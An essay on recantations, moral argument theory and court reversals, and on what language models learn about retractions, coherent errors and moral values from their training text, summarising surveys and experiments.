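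John Newton gave up commanding slave ships in 1754 because of illness, not conscience. In an account of his life published ten years later, as he was about to become a clergyman, he wrote that he had never had "the least scruple" about the lawfulness of the slave trade while he was in it. He recanted in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, published in January 1788, 34 years after his last voyage. He called the trade "a business at which my heart now shudders" and admitted that his confession came too late.

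Nobody had threatened Newton, a well-known London preacher with a comfortable post, and he could have stayed silent, as most former slave-ship captains did. Instead he told the public in his pamphlet that he had been "an active instrument" in the slave trade and had seen slaves in agony under thumbscrews. Someone who still approved of the trade would have had little reason to write this, so the pamphlet is good evidence that he had changed his mind.

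It is weaker evidence of when he changed his mind. As Tam notes, he may have done so before the campaign began and kept quiet about it. Kuran's model predicts such delays. Social pressure can therefore determine when someone recants, even if the recantation is sincere.

Newton also described slaves lying in rows below deck "like books upon a shelf". This was hard evidence in Morris's sense, because other sailors could confirm or deny it even if Newton had written the pamphlet to please his friends. Galileo's statement contained no new observation of the sky, so once readers knew about the threat, it gave them no reason to doubt Copernicus's theory.

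These cases suggest that a recantation is stronger evidence of a changed belief when the author loses something by making it, and weaker when the author would have lost more by refusing. Galileo's would then be weaker evidence than Newton's, because Galileo would have been severely punished for refusing, while Newton would have lost nothing.

Readers want to know whether the recanted claim was wrong, as well as whether the writer's belief changed. Suppose that 70% of sincere recantations give up a claim that really was wrong, compared with 50% of insincere ones. If half of all recantations are sincere, 60% of the recanted claims were wrong. If the losses that come with recanting raise the share of sincere recantations to 89%, as in the example of the columnists, this rises only to about 68%. If every recantation were sincere, it would be 70%. People have also given up a great deal to join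 cults, so a sincere change of belief can be a change to a false one.

The rule has another weakness, because an admission that hurts a person with one group may help them with another. Newton's confession was embarrassing, but it pleased the evangelical Christians around him, including his friend William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament. Whittaker Chambers, an American who had spied for the Soviet Union, broke with Communism in 1938. When he publicly accused a former comrade ten years later, he had to resign as an editor at *Time*, but his memoir of the affair became a bestseller in 1952.

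When Chambers broke with the Communist Party in 1938, he went into hiding because he feared that Soviet agents would kill him, and he could hardly have counted on finding an anti-Communist audience. His break is therefore much better evidence of a changed belief than anything he wrote once he had that audience. Similarly, a columnist who renounces caning and loses his conservative readers has probably changed his mind, but the loss shows very little if a liberal newspaper had already offered him a job.

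## What predicts the direction of moral change

People could recant sincerely and still be changing their minds in whatever direction social pressure pushed them. But if pressure alone determined the direction, the content of the arguments on each side would not predict which side gains ground, because influential people could just as easily have made it shameful to accept divorce as to condemn it. A group of Swedish researchers thinks the arguments do predict the direction, and has tested this on opinion surveys from 94 societies.

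### Arguments that work on everyone

Their moral argument theory starts from psychological research on which considerations people find morally relevant. Nearly everyone responds to appeals to harm, fairness and liberty, which concern what happens to individuals. Appeals to loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its traditions. In the theory's terms, conservatives give both kinds of appeal about equal weight, while liberals mostly ignore the second kind.

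*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) adds that people largely agree on which arguments fit which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion. For example, supporters of gay marriage appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents appeal to purity and authority. Acceptance of gay marriage therefore has the argument advantage, meaning that appeals to harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite view.

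A liberal who hears both sides is more likely to switch to the advantaged opinion than away from it. A conservative is equally likely to switch either way, but as liberals change their minds he hears the case for the advantaged opinion more often. The model uses these quantities:

- *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and of conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion.
- *q* is the share of liberals in the population.
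- *P* = *ql* + (1 − *q*)*c* is the share of the whole population that holds the advantaged opinion.
- *d* is the chance that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion in one time step.
- *s* is the chance that such an argument converts a hearer who disagrees. It applies to conservatives in both directions, and to liberals only when they switch to the advantaged opinion.
- *a* is the size of the argument advantage, from just above 0 up to 1. It lowers a liberal's chance of switching away from the advantaged opinion to (1 − *a*)*s*.

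In each step, the two shares change as follows:

change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*P* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *P*)]

change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

The first product in the brackets represents liberals who don't yet hold the opinion and meet someone who does. The second represents liberals who hold it and meet someone who doesn't, reduced by the factor 1 − *a*. This reduction doesn't apply to conservatives, so their net change is *ds*[(1 − *c*)*P* − *c*(1 − *P*)]. This simplifies to *ds*(*P* − *c*), which equals *dsq*(*l* − *c*).

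Suppose two-thirds of the population are liberals, half of each group holds the advantaged opinion, *a* is 0.5 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first step, the share of liberals who hold the opinion rises by 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0125, from 50% to 51.25%. The conservative share doesn't change, because the two shares, *l* and *c*, start out equal. In the second step the gap between them is 0.0125, so the conservative share rises by 0.1 × ⅔ × 0.0125, or about 0.0008, while the liberal share rises by another 0.012. The conservative share keeps rising as long as the liberal share is higher.

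In the model, liberals change their views because of the content of the arguments, while conservatives drift towards whatever the rest of the population thinks. So even in a theory about arguments, much of the change comes from hearing one opinion more often than another.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues tested the theory on 33 moral questions that two international survey programmes had asked at least twice since the 1980s. To measure argument advantage, they asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to give an opinion on an issue and then rate, from 0 to 1, how well various arguments could support that opinion and the opposite one. The advantage is the average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments on one side minus the average on the other. Accepting homosexuality had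 the largest advantage, 0.57. American and Greek ratings agreed almost perfectly, as did those of men and women and of younger and older people.

The researchers then tested five predictions. The first three results are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last two are regression coefficients, and the theory predicts only that they are positive. A society is more "morally liberal" here if its people rely more on harm and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity.

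| Prediction | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different societies change in similar ways | 0.57 to 0.95 across 300 random splits of the societies | not applicable |
| The pattern is similar in earlier and later periods | 0.66 (25 issues) | 0.38 to 0.86 |
| Opinion moves towards the side with the argument advantage | 0.87 (10 issues, first survey programme) | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| | 0.54 (15 issues, second programme) | 0.04 to 0.83 |
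| | 0.63 (all 33 issues) | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| Morally liberal societies had already moved further at the first survey | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.45 |
| Morally liberal societies then moved faster | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.32 |

The researchers preregistered only the third prediction, publishing their plan for testing it before they collected the ratings. The results matched all five predictions, although two of the intervals come close to zero. Views on homosexuality changed fastest. The odds that someone would call it justifiable (the share who did divided by the share who did not) rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, a society where 30% called it justifiable would reach about 45% in ten years.

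A correlation of 0.63 still allows many wrong predictions. In the estimates that use all the data, opinion moved towards the advantaged side on 19 of the 33 issues and away from it on 11. On the other three, the advantage or the change rounds to zero. Excluding those three, the theory predicted the direction correctly on 15 of the 18 issues where the advantage was at least 0.2, but on only 4 of the 12 where it was smaller, so a weak advantage seems to matter less than other influences on opinion.

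The failed predictions include one about giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens. Support for this fell despite an advantage of 0.47. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration gave people practical worries that moral arguments don't cover, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. Another failed prediction was about parents beating their children. The arguments clearly favour the view that this is unjustifiable, yet acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 countries with data. Some estimates rest on only two surveys per country, so the rise may not be a lasting trend.

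The 33 issues also overlap. Homosexuality, premarital sex and adultery each appear twice, abortion appears three times, and most of the issues that best fit the theory concern sex, marriage or the family. The decline of religion could explain many of these changes even if arguments about harm had no effect. The researchers also tested whether appeals to loyalty, authority and purity predicted change, and found a correlation of −0.65. They take this as support for their theory, since opinion moved away from the side that such appeals favour. But the correlation is about as strong as the one for harm, fairness and liberty, and a loss of respect for religious and traditional authority would also produce it.

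### Persuasion in an experiment and in daily life

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether arguments cause people to change their minds, which a survey trend can't show. In 2018, 375 Americans rated their agreement with nine positions on a scale from −100 to 100. The positions included banning pornography, legalising same-sex marriage and not cutting the military budget. Participants rated them again about a week later, after being randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group read no arguments, another read a short argument from care or fairness for each position, and the third read a short argument from loyalty, authority or purity for each position.

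| Average change in agreement | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Care or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Compared with people who read nothing, conservatives moved by 8 points after reading arguments from care or fairness and by 9 after reading arguments from loyalty, authority or purity. Liberals moved by about 9 points after the first kind, but the second had no detectable effect on them. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* takes its title from Strimling's description of this asymmetry.

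The effects are small on a 200-point scale, and the researchers measured them immediately, so they may have faded by the next day. Small effects could still add up over decades. The philosophers Kumar and May (2023) compare moral arguments to avocado seeds, which can take a dozen years to bear fruit.

Evidence from ordinary conversation also fits the theory, but it is less conclusive. In the two American surveys that Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling analysed in 2022, liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral opinions than liberals who rarely did, especially on issues where the argument advantage was large. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. But the pattern among liberals may arise because those who already hold the full set of liberal opinions enjoy talking about politics more.

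The theory predicts changes in manners less well. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do things like laugh, argue or eat in settings like a library or a job interview. They compared some of the answers with a survey from the early 2000s. On a six-point scale, crying had become more acceptable by 0.56 points and listening to headphones by 0.48, while flirting had become less acceptable by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31.

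The researchers had predicted that people would become more permissive in general, less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour, and more tolerant of vulgar behaviour as they cared less about purity. The last prediction failed because the most vulgar behaviour became less acceptable. Perhaps people now see some of it, such as flirting with a colleague, as harming its target. But if researchers can reclassify an offence as harmful after people have become less tolerant of it, their theory will fit almost any result.

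### Harm as a debating tactic

People who argue about politics can reclassify things too. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies on sex work and abortion, which the psychologist Thekla Morgenroth and three colleagues ran with 3,431 Americans. Both supporters and opponents of decriminalising sex work said harm was very important to their view, but how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they took. Caring about fairness predicted support and caring about purity predicted opposition. The results for abortion were similar.

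In two of the experiments, participants read either that decriminalising sex work would make it more dangerous or that decriminalisation would make it safer. Opponents of decriminalisation who read that it would increase harm rated harm as highly important to their position, while those who read that it would reduce harm played harm down and emphasised other principles. In another pair of studies, both Republicans and Democrats expected harm arguments to persuade their political opponents better than arguments from purity or fairness.

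This finding counts against the idea that people hold moral opinions because of the reasons they give. It is less of a problem for moral argument theory, which requires harm arguments to persuade listeners, not to motivate speakers. The researchers measured this difference between what motivates and what persuades, and a politician who opposes sex work on religious grounds but talks only about trafficking is relying on it. Fairness and purity, the principles that did predict opinions, are also on opposite sides of the theory's main division.

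Strategic arguing is a bigger problem for the assumption that argument advantages stay fixed. If campaigners could find an equally good harm argument for any position, every advantage would disappear. The close agreement between American and Greek raters suggests that they can't, or at least haven't yet. Some people are also reluctant to argue in terms they dislike. PsyPost's *liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* reports that liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it appealed to values like loyalty and purity. The framing made little difference to conservatives' willingness to share a message against abortion rights.

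### Nothing in the model refers to truth

Even if every test of the theory had succeeded, the results would show that reasons influence moral opinion, not that the reasons are good. The number *a* measures which arguments people think they could use for an opinion, and the raters did not have to judge whether those arguments were sound. For example, an appeal to liberty supports letting people take soft drugs whether or not the drugs ruin their lives.

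The model favours arguments from the most widely shared premises, and these premises could be false. In a country where everyone cared about honour but only some people cared about the harm that duels do, arguments from honour would have the advantage, and the model would predict that duelling becomes more popular.

A realist can reply that a model of how physicists persuade one another need not mention protons either. It could describe only who talks to whom and what kind of evidence convinces them, even if physicists were in fact learning about protons. For realists, the important question is why appeals to harm, fairness and liberty convince nearly everyone. They can say that suffering really is a reason against an act, and that people everywhere can recognise this. Rules about purity, by contrast, vary widely from place to place, as we would expect if they reflected local custom. On this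 reply, moral argument theory explains how the convergence on liberal values that Huemer attributes to moral learning happens.

Sceptics can again point to self-interest, since everybody can be hurt. A religious conservative could accept moral realism and still reject the reply. If loyalty and sanctity are genuine moral reasons, liberals miss part of the moral truth, much as a colour-blind person misses some colours. Public opinion would then move towards error on every issue where those reasons should outweigh the others.

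The disagreement matters for the likelihood ratio. Suppose society corrects a claim whenever the opposing side has the argument advantage, and the advantaged side is right on 70% of issues, whatever people believed beforehand. Society then corrects 70% of wrong claims and 30% of right ones, so the ratio is about 2.3. If the advantaged side is right only half the time, the ratio is 1. The surveys measure which side had the advantage and which side gained, but they can't measure how often the advantaged side was right.

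Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing sound and unsound arguments of the same kind. Some harm arguments rest on claims that have turned out to be false, such as that gay parents damage their children. If these lose support faster than equally popular harm arguments with true premises, opinion is responding to evidence as well as to the type of argument. Jansson and Strimling's experiment could not detect this because it did not make that comparison.

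### Corrections that later corrections undo

Another way to test moral corrections is to see whether they last. If one correction undoes another, and nothing relevant has changed in between, at least one of the two was a mistake. Suppose a society makes 100 moral corrections and later reverses 20 of them. At least 20 of its 120 corrections were then wrong, so at most about 83% were right.

Journals almost never reverse a retraction. Reinstated papers, which the Retraction Watch Database labels separately, make up far less than 1% of its entries. Scientists do sometimes undo a correction in other ways. In 1903 the palaeontologist Elmer Riggs concluded that *Brontosaurus* was the same genus as *Apatosaurus*. Three researchers separated the two again in 2015, after comparing hundreds of skeletal features. Their conclusion depended partly on where they drew the line between genera, but anyone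 who doubts it can examine the same bones.

The US Supreme Court leaves a similarly clear record when it changes its mind about what the constitution protects. The political scientist David Schultz counted 25,544 opinions and judgments after oral argument between 1789 and 2020, and 145 cases in which the Court reversed its own constitutional precedents. That is about 0.6%, though many of the 25,544 did not concern the constitution. The Court has occasionally reversed a reversal. In 1976 it overruled a 1968 decision that had let Congress set wages and hours for some state employees, and in 1985 it overruled the 1976 decision. Justice Harry Blackmun voted with the majority in 1976 but changed sides in 1985, because experience had shown that judges could not apply the rule consistently.

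Two better-known overrulings went in opposite political directions. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that states could make gay sex a crime. It overruled that decision in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), where Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that *Bowers* had been wrong when the Court decided it. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973. Justice Samuel Alito likewise called *Roe* "egregiously wrong from the start".

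The Court overruled *Bowers* and *Roe* largely because its membership had changed, much as Wikipedia's articles on homeopathy changed largely because different people were in charge of them. Neither overruling required a sitting justice to change his or her mind about the earlier decision. Three justices who took part in *Bowers* were still on the Court in 2003. John Paul Stevens had dissented in *Bowers* and voted to overrule it, William Rehnquist still supported it, and Sandra Day O'Connor voted against the Texas law but declined to overrule *Bowers*. Lewis Powell, who had cast a deciding vote in 1986, said in 1990 that he had probably made a mistake, but he had already retired. In *Dobbs*, three of the five votes to overrule *Roe* came from justices appointed since 2017.

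Public opinion had moved before *Lawrence*. In Gallup's polls, about a third of Americans thought gay relations should be legal in 1986, and 60% did in May 2003. *Dobbs* went against most people's views. Pew found that 57% of Americans disapproved of the decision, and about six in ten thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases in both 2022 and 2024. The law therefore changed without a reversal in moral opinion. The justices in *Dobbs* also did not claim to settle whether abortion is wrong, since they left the question to elected legislatures.

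### Diversity statements from 2020 to 2025

American companies changed course much faster than the Court. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, hundreds of companies published statements condemning racism and promising to hire or support more black people. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the 50 largest had pledged $49.5 billion to the cause, though more than 90% of it was loans and investments they could profit from.

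The *New York Times* found that by March 2025, the number of large American companies in the S&P 500 using the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" in their annual reports had fallen by nearly 60% in a year. Many still described similar programmes in other words, so companies had dropped the phrase more often than the policy.

Public opinion had also shifted, but at different times. According to Pew, support for the Black Lives Matter movement fell from 67% of American adults in June 2020 to 55% that September, and was 52% in early 2025. The share of workers who thought it was good for employers to focus on diversity fell only from 56% in 2023 to 52% in late 2024. The companies' retreat fits the timing of legal and political events better. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against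 corporate diversity programmes they considered illegal.

Companies rarely said that their earlier moral claims had been wrong. Meta, for example, told its staff in January 2025 that the legal and policy landscape was changing. If a company would publish whatever current pressure favours, neither its making a statement nor its withdrawing one is evidence about racial justice. Companies that resist the pressure give better evidence of what their leaders believe. Costco's board defended its diversity programme in January 2025, and shareholders cast more than 98% of their votes against a proposal to examine the programme's risks.

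### What a reversal can show

A reversal alone does not show which position was mistaken. Someone who thinks racial diversity programmes are unjust will say that companies were wrong in 2020 and corrected themselves in 2025, while someone who thinks they are fair will say the opposite. Both could agree that most companies were poor guides to whether the programmes are fair. Sometimes neither position was mistaken, because circumstances changed. A hiring policy that was lawful and useful one year might be neither five years later.

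A lack of reversals also doesn't show that a correction was right. The Catholic Church kept Galileo's *Dialogue* on its list of forbidden books until 1835, two centuries after it made him recant. Journals rarely reverse retractions, partly because most retracted papers deserved retraction, but also because few editors reopen closed cases.

When a moral correction is later reversed, the reversal may be a case of learning if new evidence has appeared or people have lived with the results of the first decision. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919, largely because campaigners had argued that drinking ruined families. They repealed the ban in 1933, after years of bootlegging and gang violence. Repeal was partly economic, since the government badly needed tax revenue during the Depression, but voters had also seen the harm the ban did.

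Some moral corrections never appear in a count of reversals. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman against her will because officials judged her "feeble-minded". States gradually stopped the practice and repealed their laws, and Virginia's legislature expressed regret in 2001, but the Court has never formally overruled the decision.

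## What language models learn from the two records of correction

A reader of *Buck v. Bell* can look up what happened next, but a language model that can't search the web depends on what it learned in training. A later correction helps the model only if training linked it to the earlier text. Retractions are a good place to look for such links because journals label them and every paper has a fixed title.

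### Retractions that models miss

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted papers that had drawn a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training text ended. Thelwall gave each model the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

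GPT OSS 120B answered yes for 29 of the papers (18%), Gemma 3 27B for 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B for 19 (12%). All three answered yes for the same 14 papers. Independent answers would have overlapped on fewer than one, so these were not lucky guesses. But the reasons the models gave were often wrong. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma's answer mentioned fabricated data, while the journal's notice described problems with where the materials came from and how the researchers had measured and processed the results.

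The low scores may be partly due to how the question was worded. When the models answered no, they often added that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, as if the task were to search that text for one. A model may also have learned that a famous claim about superconductivity was discredited, but not have linked this to that paper.

Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals. The answers included 28 false claims of retraction and about 48,800 correct ones. A famous retracted paper was roughly 260 times as likely to get a yes as an ordinary unretracted one. Even so, if journals have retracted 12 papers in 10,000, only about 24% of the yes answers about randomly chosen papers would be right. The true share is probably lower, since models presumably learn less about obscure retractions than famous ones.

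The models were no better at finding mistakes for themselves. When Thelwall asked whether the unretracted papers contained clear errors in their methods, the models' answer was yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the papers, depending on the model and the journal.

Language models hardly need correction notices to learn about the largest moral corrections. So many pages condemn slavery that a model could learn which view prevails without linking a single apology to the claim it withdrew. It is less clear what a model would learn if the right and wrong views were equally common.

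### Right and wrong sums

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

In one version of the text, the errors were random. The correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, but a wrong solution might contain a slip and end with 2x + 11. In another version, the errors were coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions all followed the same rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5.

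Krestnikov then measured how much probability a trained model gave to the correct solution:

correct share = probability of the correct solution ÷ (that probability + the probabilities of all the wrong solutions his program could have written)

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were scattered, models with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0% on the first set of problems and 59.4% on the second. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the first set, but on the second, models with 12 million parameters or more did.

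When the error was coherent, the correct solution had no advantage in models of any size. The score at 86 million parameters was 48.8%, or 49.3% counting only problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long. Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs after consistently replacing "France" with "Japan", "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

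The one exception came from a separate experiment, in which the false rule added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. Models with 86 million parameters then preferred the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and the smallest models did so 62.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so nobody knows which kinds of consistent error eliminate the preference for correct answers.

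He also trained larger models, of up to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems they had not seen.

| Errors in the training text | 418 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 56.8% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| A digit in the problem determines the error | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
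| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

In the third row, a digit in the problem determined which of ten possible errors each wrong solution used. The models could partly learn this pattern, and the correct share fell below half. That doesn't mean they adopted the error, since the correct solution still held about 64% to 72% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong solution that fit the pattern. The low scores may also mean that these models were less sure of their arithmetic.

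Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. The most important was that models favour truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. He had reasoned that training compresses text and that a correct rule takes less space to store than a list of unrelated mistakes. His evidence came from comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, which can mislead. If a model gives 50% to the right answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the right answer wins every comparison, although right and wrong answers have equal probability overall. When he used two false rules instead of one, the correct solution went from winning 47% of comparisons to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48%.

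He also withdrew the claims that models score below chance against coherent errors and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. Compression is still in the paper's title, but he now calls it an interpretation, not something he measured. He makes no claims about production models, which are far larger.

### From sums to morals

These results suggest an argument about morality, although they don't test it:

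1. Training a model to predict text does not make it favour a correct answer over a coherent error that is at least as common.
2. The moral errors of an era are coherent, and most of its writers share them.
3. So training a model on that era's text does not make it favour moral truth over those errors.

If this is right, a model trained in 1780 would have learned that slavery was acceptable, and one trained today may be learning errors that we can't yet see. The argument doesn't require moral realism, because people can also be wrong by their own principles.

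Unless it is qualified, the first premise also applies to shared errors of fact, because they are coherent too. For centuries European doctors treated fevers by bleeding the patient, and they had a consistent theory of why it worked. A model trained on their books would have recommended bleeding. But the same libraries later acquired evidence against it. In the 1830s the French doctor Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early in the illness with others bled later, and found that the treatment did much less than its supporters claimed. A model that had to predict both his tables and the textbooks would have made better predictions if it had learned that the textbooks were wrong.

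One of Krestnikov's side experiments supports this. When he added steps that checked the coherent errors against other kinds of problem, the smallest models rated the correct solution as more probable in 71% of comparisons, up from 47%. For models with 86 million parameters, the figure rose from 51% to 61%. He measured this only by paired comparisons, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed with his better measure.

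Moral errors that rest on false facts face the same kind of check. Southern newspapers, for example, were full of advertisements for runaway slaves. A model trained on them would probably have learned to predict that slaves would try to escape, no matter how often slaveholders wrote that their slaves were content. So the argument from coherent errors is strongest for disputes that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts, such as whether slaves' suffering matters.

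The second premise is only partly true, because an era's moral errors often conflict with its own principles, as American slavery conflicted with the claim that all men are created equal. But a model can learn an exception as easily as a principle if writers make the exception consistently, and many Americans who wrote "all men" did not have slaves in mind.

A realist might reply that moral errors look coherent only within one society. Over many centuries and countries, people have made incompatible mistakes, while the truth has stayed the same. If a model were trained on all of their writing, the moral errors in its training data would then be more like Krestnikov's scattered errors.

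This is less encouraging than it would be if the errors were unpredictable. The date and place of a text are strong clues to which moral view it contains, much like the digit that determined the error in Krestnikov's sums. From "Charleston, 1850" at the top of a letter, a model can predict fairly well what the writer thinks about slavery. Predicting the letter then doesn't reward the model for treating the moralities of Charleston and Boston as rival answers to one question.

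The text also contains dissent. In Krestnikov's experiments, how much a correct minority helped depended on its share of the solutions and on whether the errors followed a single rule. When 60% of the solutions in the training text followed one false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, the figure was 90%. Scattered errors did much less damage. With four of them for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, when copying the frequencies in the text would have given it 20%.

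Early opponents of slavery often faced a united majority. A model trained on the text of their time could probably have continued an abolitionist pamphlet in the right style, because its training would have included predicting such pamphlets, but it would not have argued against slavery by default. Most text about slavery now condemns it, so frequency alone would lead a model trained today to do the same. On any moral question that most writers still get wrong, frequency would push the model toward the same error.

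### What writers believe and what is so

Another objection is that a model doesn't have to accept any writer's claims as true. Suppose that in a story, Anna leaves her umbrella in the hall and her son takes it while she is upstairs. To predict what happens next, a model has to use both Anna's belief that the umbrella is in the hall, since she will look for it there, and the fact that it is gone. A model that learned only what characters believe would predict badly, so training favors models that represent the facts separately.

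Stories about morality rarely have an equivalent of the missing umbrella. Whether a teacher who canes a pupil later feels remorse depends on the author. In a novel by someone who approves of caning, the teacher who didn't cane is the one with regrets. A model could learn what each author thinks of caning and predict these endings without representing whether caning is wrong.

There is some evidence that models track whose morality they are reproducing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Simmons's finding that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This supports the claim that models represent different people's views separately, but it is not evidence that they also represent a correct view.

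Even for facts, it can be hard to find what a model represents as true. Some methods search its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for a signal that behaves as truth should, for example by giving a statement and its denial opposite values. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary signals can meet one leading method's criteria as well as knowledge can. In their experiments, such methods seemed to find whatever signal was most prominent.

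*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about this work, describes a test in which a model classifies descriptions as being about a company or something else. The researchers added a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who always gets companies wrong and everything else right. About half of the detectors they trained picked up Alice's answers instead of the correct ones. The researchers could tell which detectors had failed because they already knew which descriptions were about companies. Someone looking for a model's representation of moral truth would have no agreed answers to check against, and might mistake a character's views for it.

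### Moral judgements in current models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies a related method to moral questions. The study covers four base models, which have been trained to predict the next token but not to act as chatbots. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, works without humans labeling which answers are right. It starts with random answers to a few moral questions, then repeatedly revises them and adds new ones, looking for a set in which each answer helps the model predict the others and no answers contradict each other.

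On 2,024 questions from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements, the method's answers agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. The method also did better than the chatbot versions of the same models. On everyday moral questions from another test, ETHICS, the smaller Llama model's agreement with human judgements rose from 65% to 86%. On questions about which of two outcomes was more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60%.

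So base models contain a fairly coherent morality that resembles ours, and people can bring it out without teaching it. But the scores measure only agreement with human raters. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what people think, not a standard of what is right. ETHICS used raters from the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded questions on which they disagreed. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes the contested questions, where a model that had learned moral truth might answer differently from one that had learned popular opinion.

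Alizadeh and colleagues also used a test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models judged statements that various groups of people have a certain right, and any denial counted as bias. The base models failed on 12.0% of the statements, the chatbots on 9.9%, and the coherence method on 4.1%. This test compares the models with a document instead of with raters, but governments negotiated the document, so it also records an agreement. Some of the failures may not have been moral errors. A denial that poor people *have* a certain right may describe how they are treated in practice, and all the models did better on statements that people *should* have the right.

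*Are base models aligned by default?*, a less formal experiment, tested what base models do when nobody asks for a moral judgement. It gave Qwen3 base models descriptions of 28 requests, such as one for a fake bank email, and had them continue the phrase "I would choose to". Of the probability that went to verbs the author had classified, verbs for refusing received 4% in the smallest model and 76% in the largest. The author wrote the lists of good and bad verbs, so this measures agreement with one person, though few people would defend the fake email. The training text probably also includes conversations in which chatbots refuse such requests, and the larger models may simply have learned to imitate them better.

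In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish moral value from other kinds of value. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action and the quality of the grammar varied independently, and asked people and models to rate both. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.33 for Gemma-2 9B. For example, Qwen gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 out of 10 for grammar. Four other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, did not differ detectably from people.

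Morality affected the models' grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected their moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Some models also rated objects as more valuable when the objects appeared beside a good deed. Perhaps these models had learned a general representation of approval that affected whatever they rated. When Cho and colleagues removed the moral signal from the models' activations, the confusion went away.

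The researchers compared the models' answers on morality and grammar with human ratings, and their answers on objects with shop prices. A watch's shop price doesn't depend on what raters think of it, so the researchers could show that a model had the price wrong. They had no such independent standard for morality, so the best possible score was perfect agreement with the 41 people who rated each sentence.

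How closely models agree with people also depends on when the people were surveyed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares models' answers with three successive waves of the World Values Survey. For the five countries whose values the models matched well, the match was closest in the latest wave. We would expect this if models learn current opinion, but a realist who thinks opinion is improving would expect it too.

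### Models trained on old books

Models trained on historical text could in principle separate moral progress from changes in opinion, because they contain moral views that most people have since rejected. In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, which uses nine centuries of text and 18 models that represent the values of different centuries. One of its tasks is to predict how values will change next. Methods score well by agreeing with the models of later centuries, so the benchmark measures how well they anticipate opinion. It measures moral progress only if later values are better, as the name ProgressGym implies. The researchers built the historical models by further training Llama 3, a modern model, on old texts, so some of its modern views may have remained.

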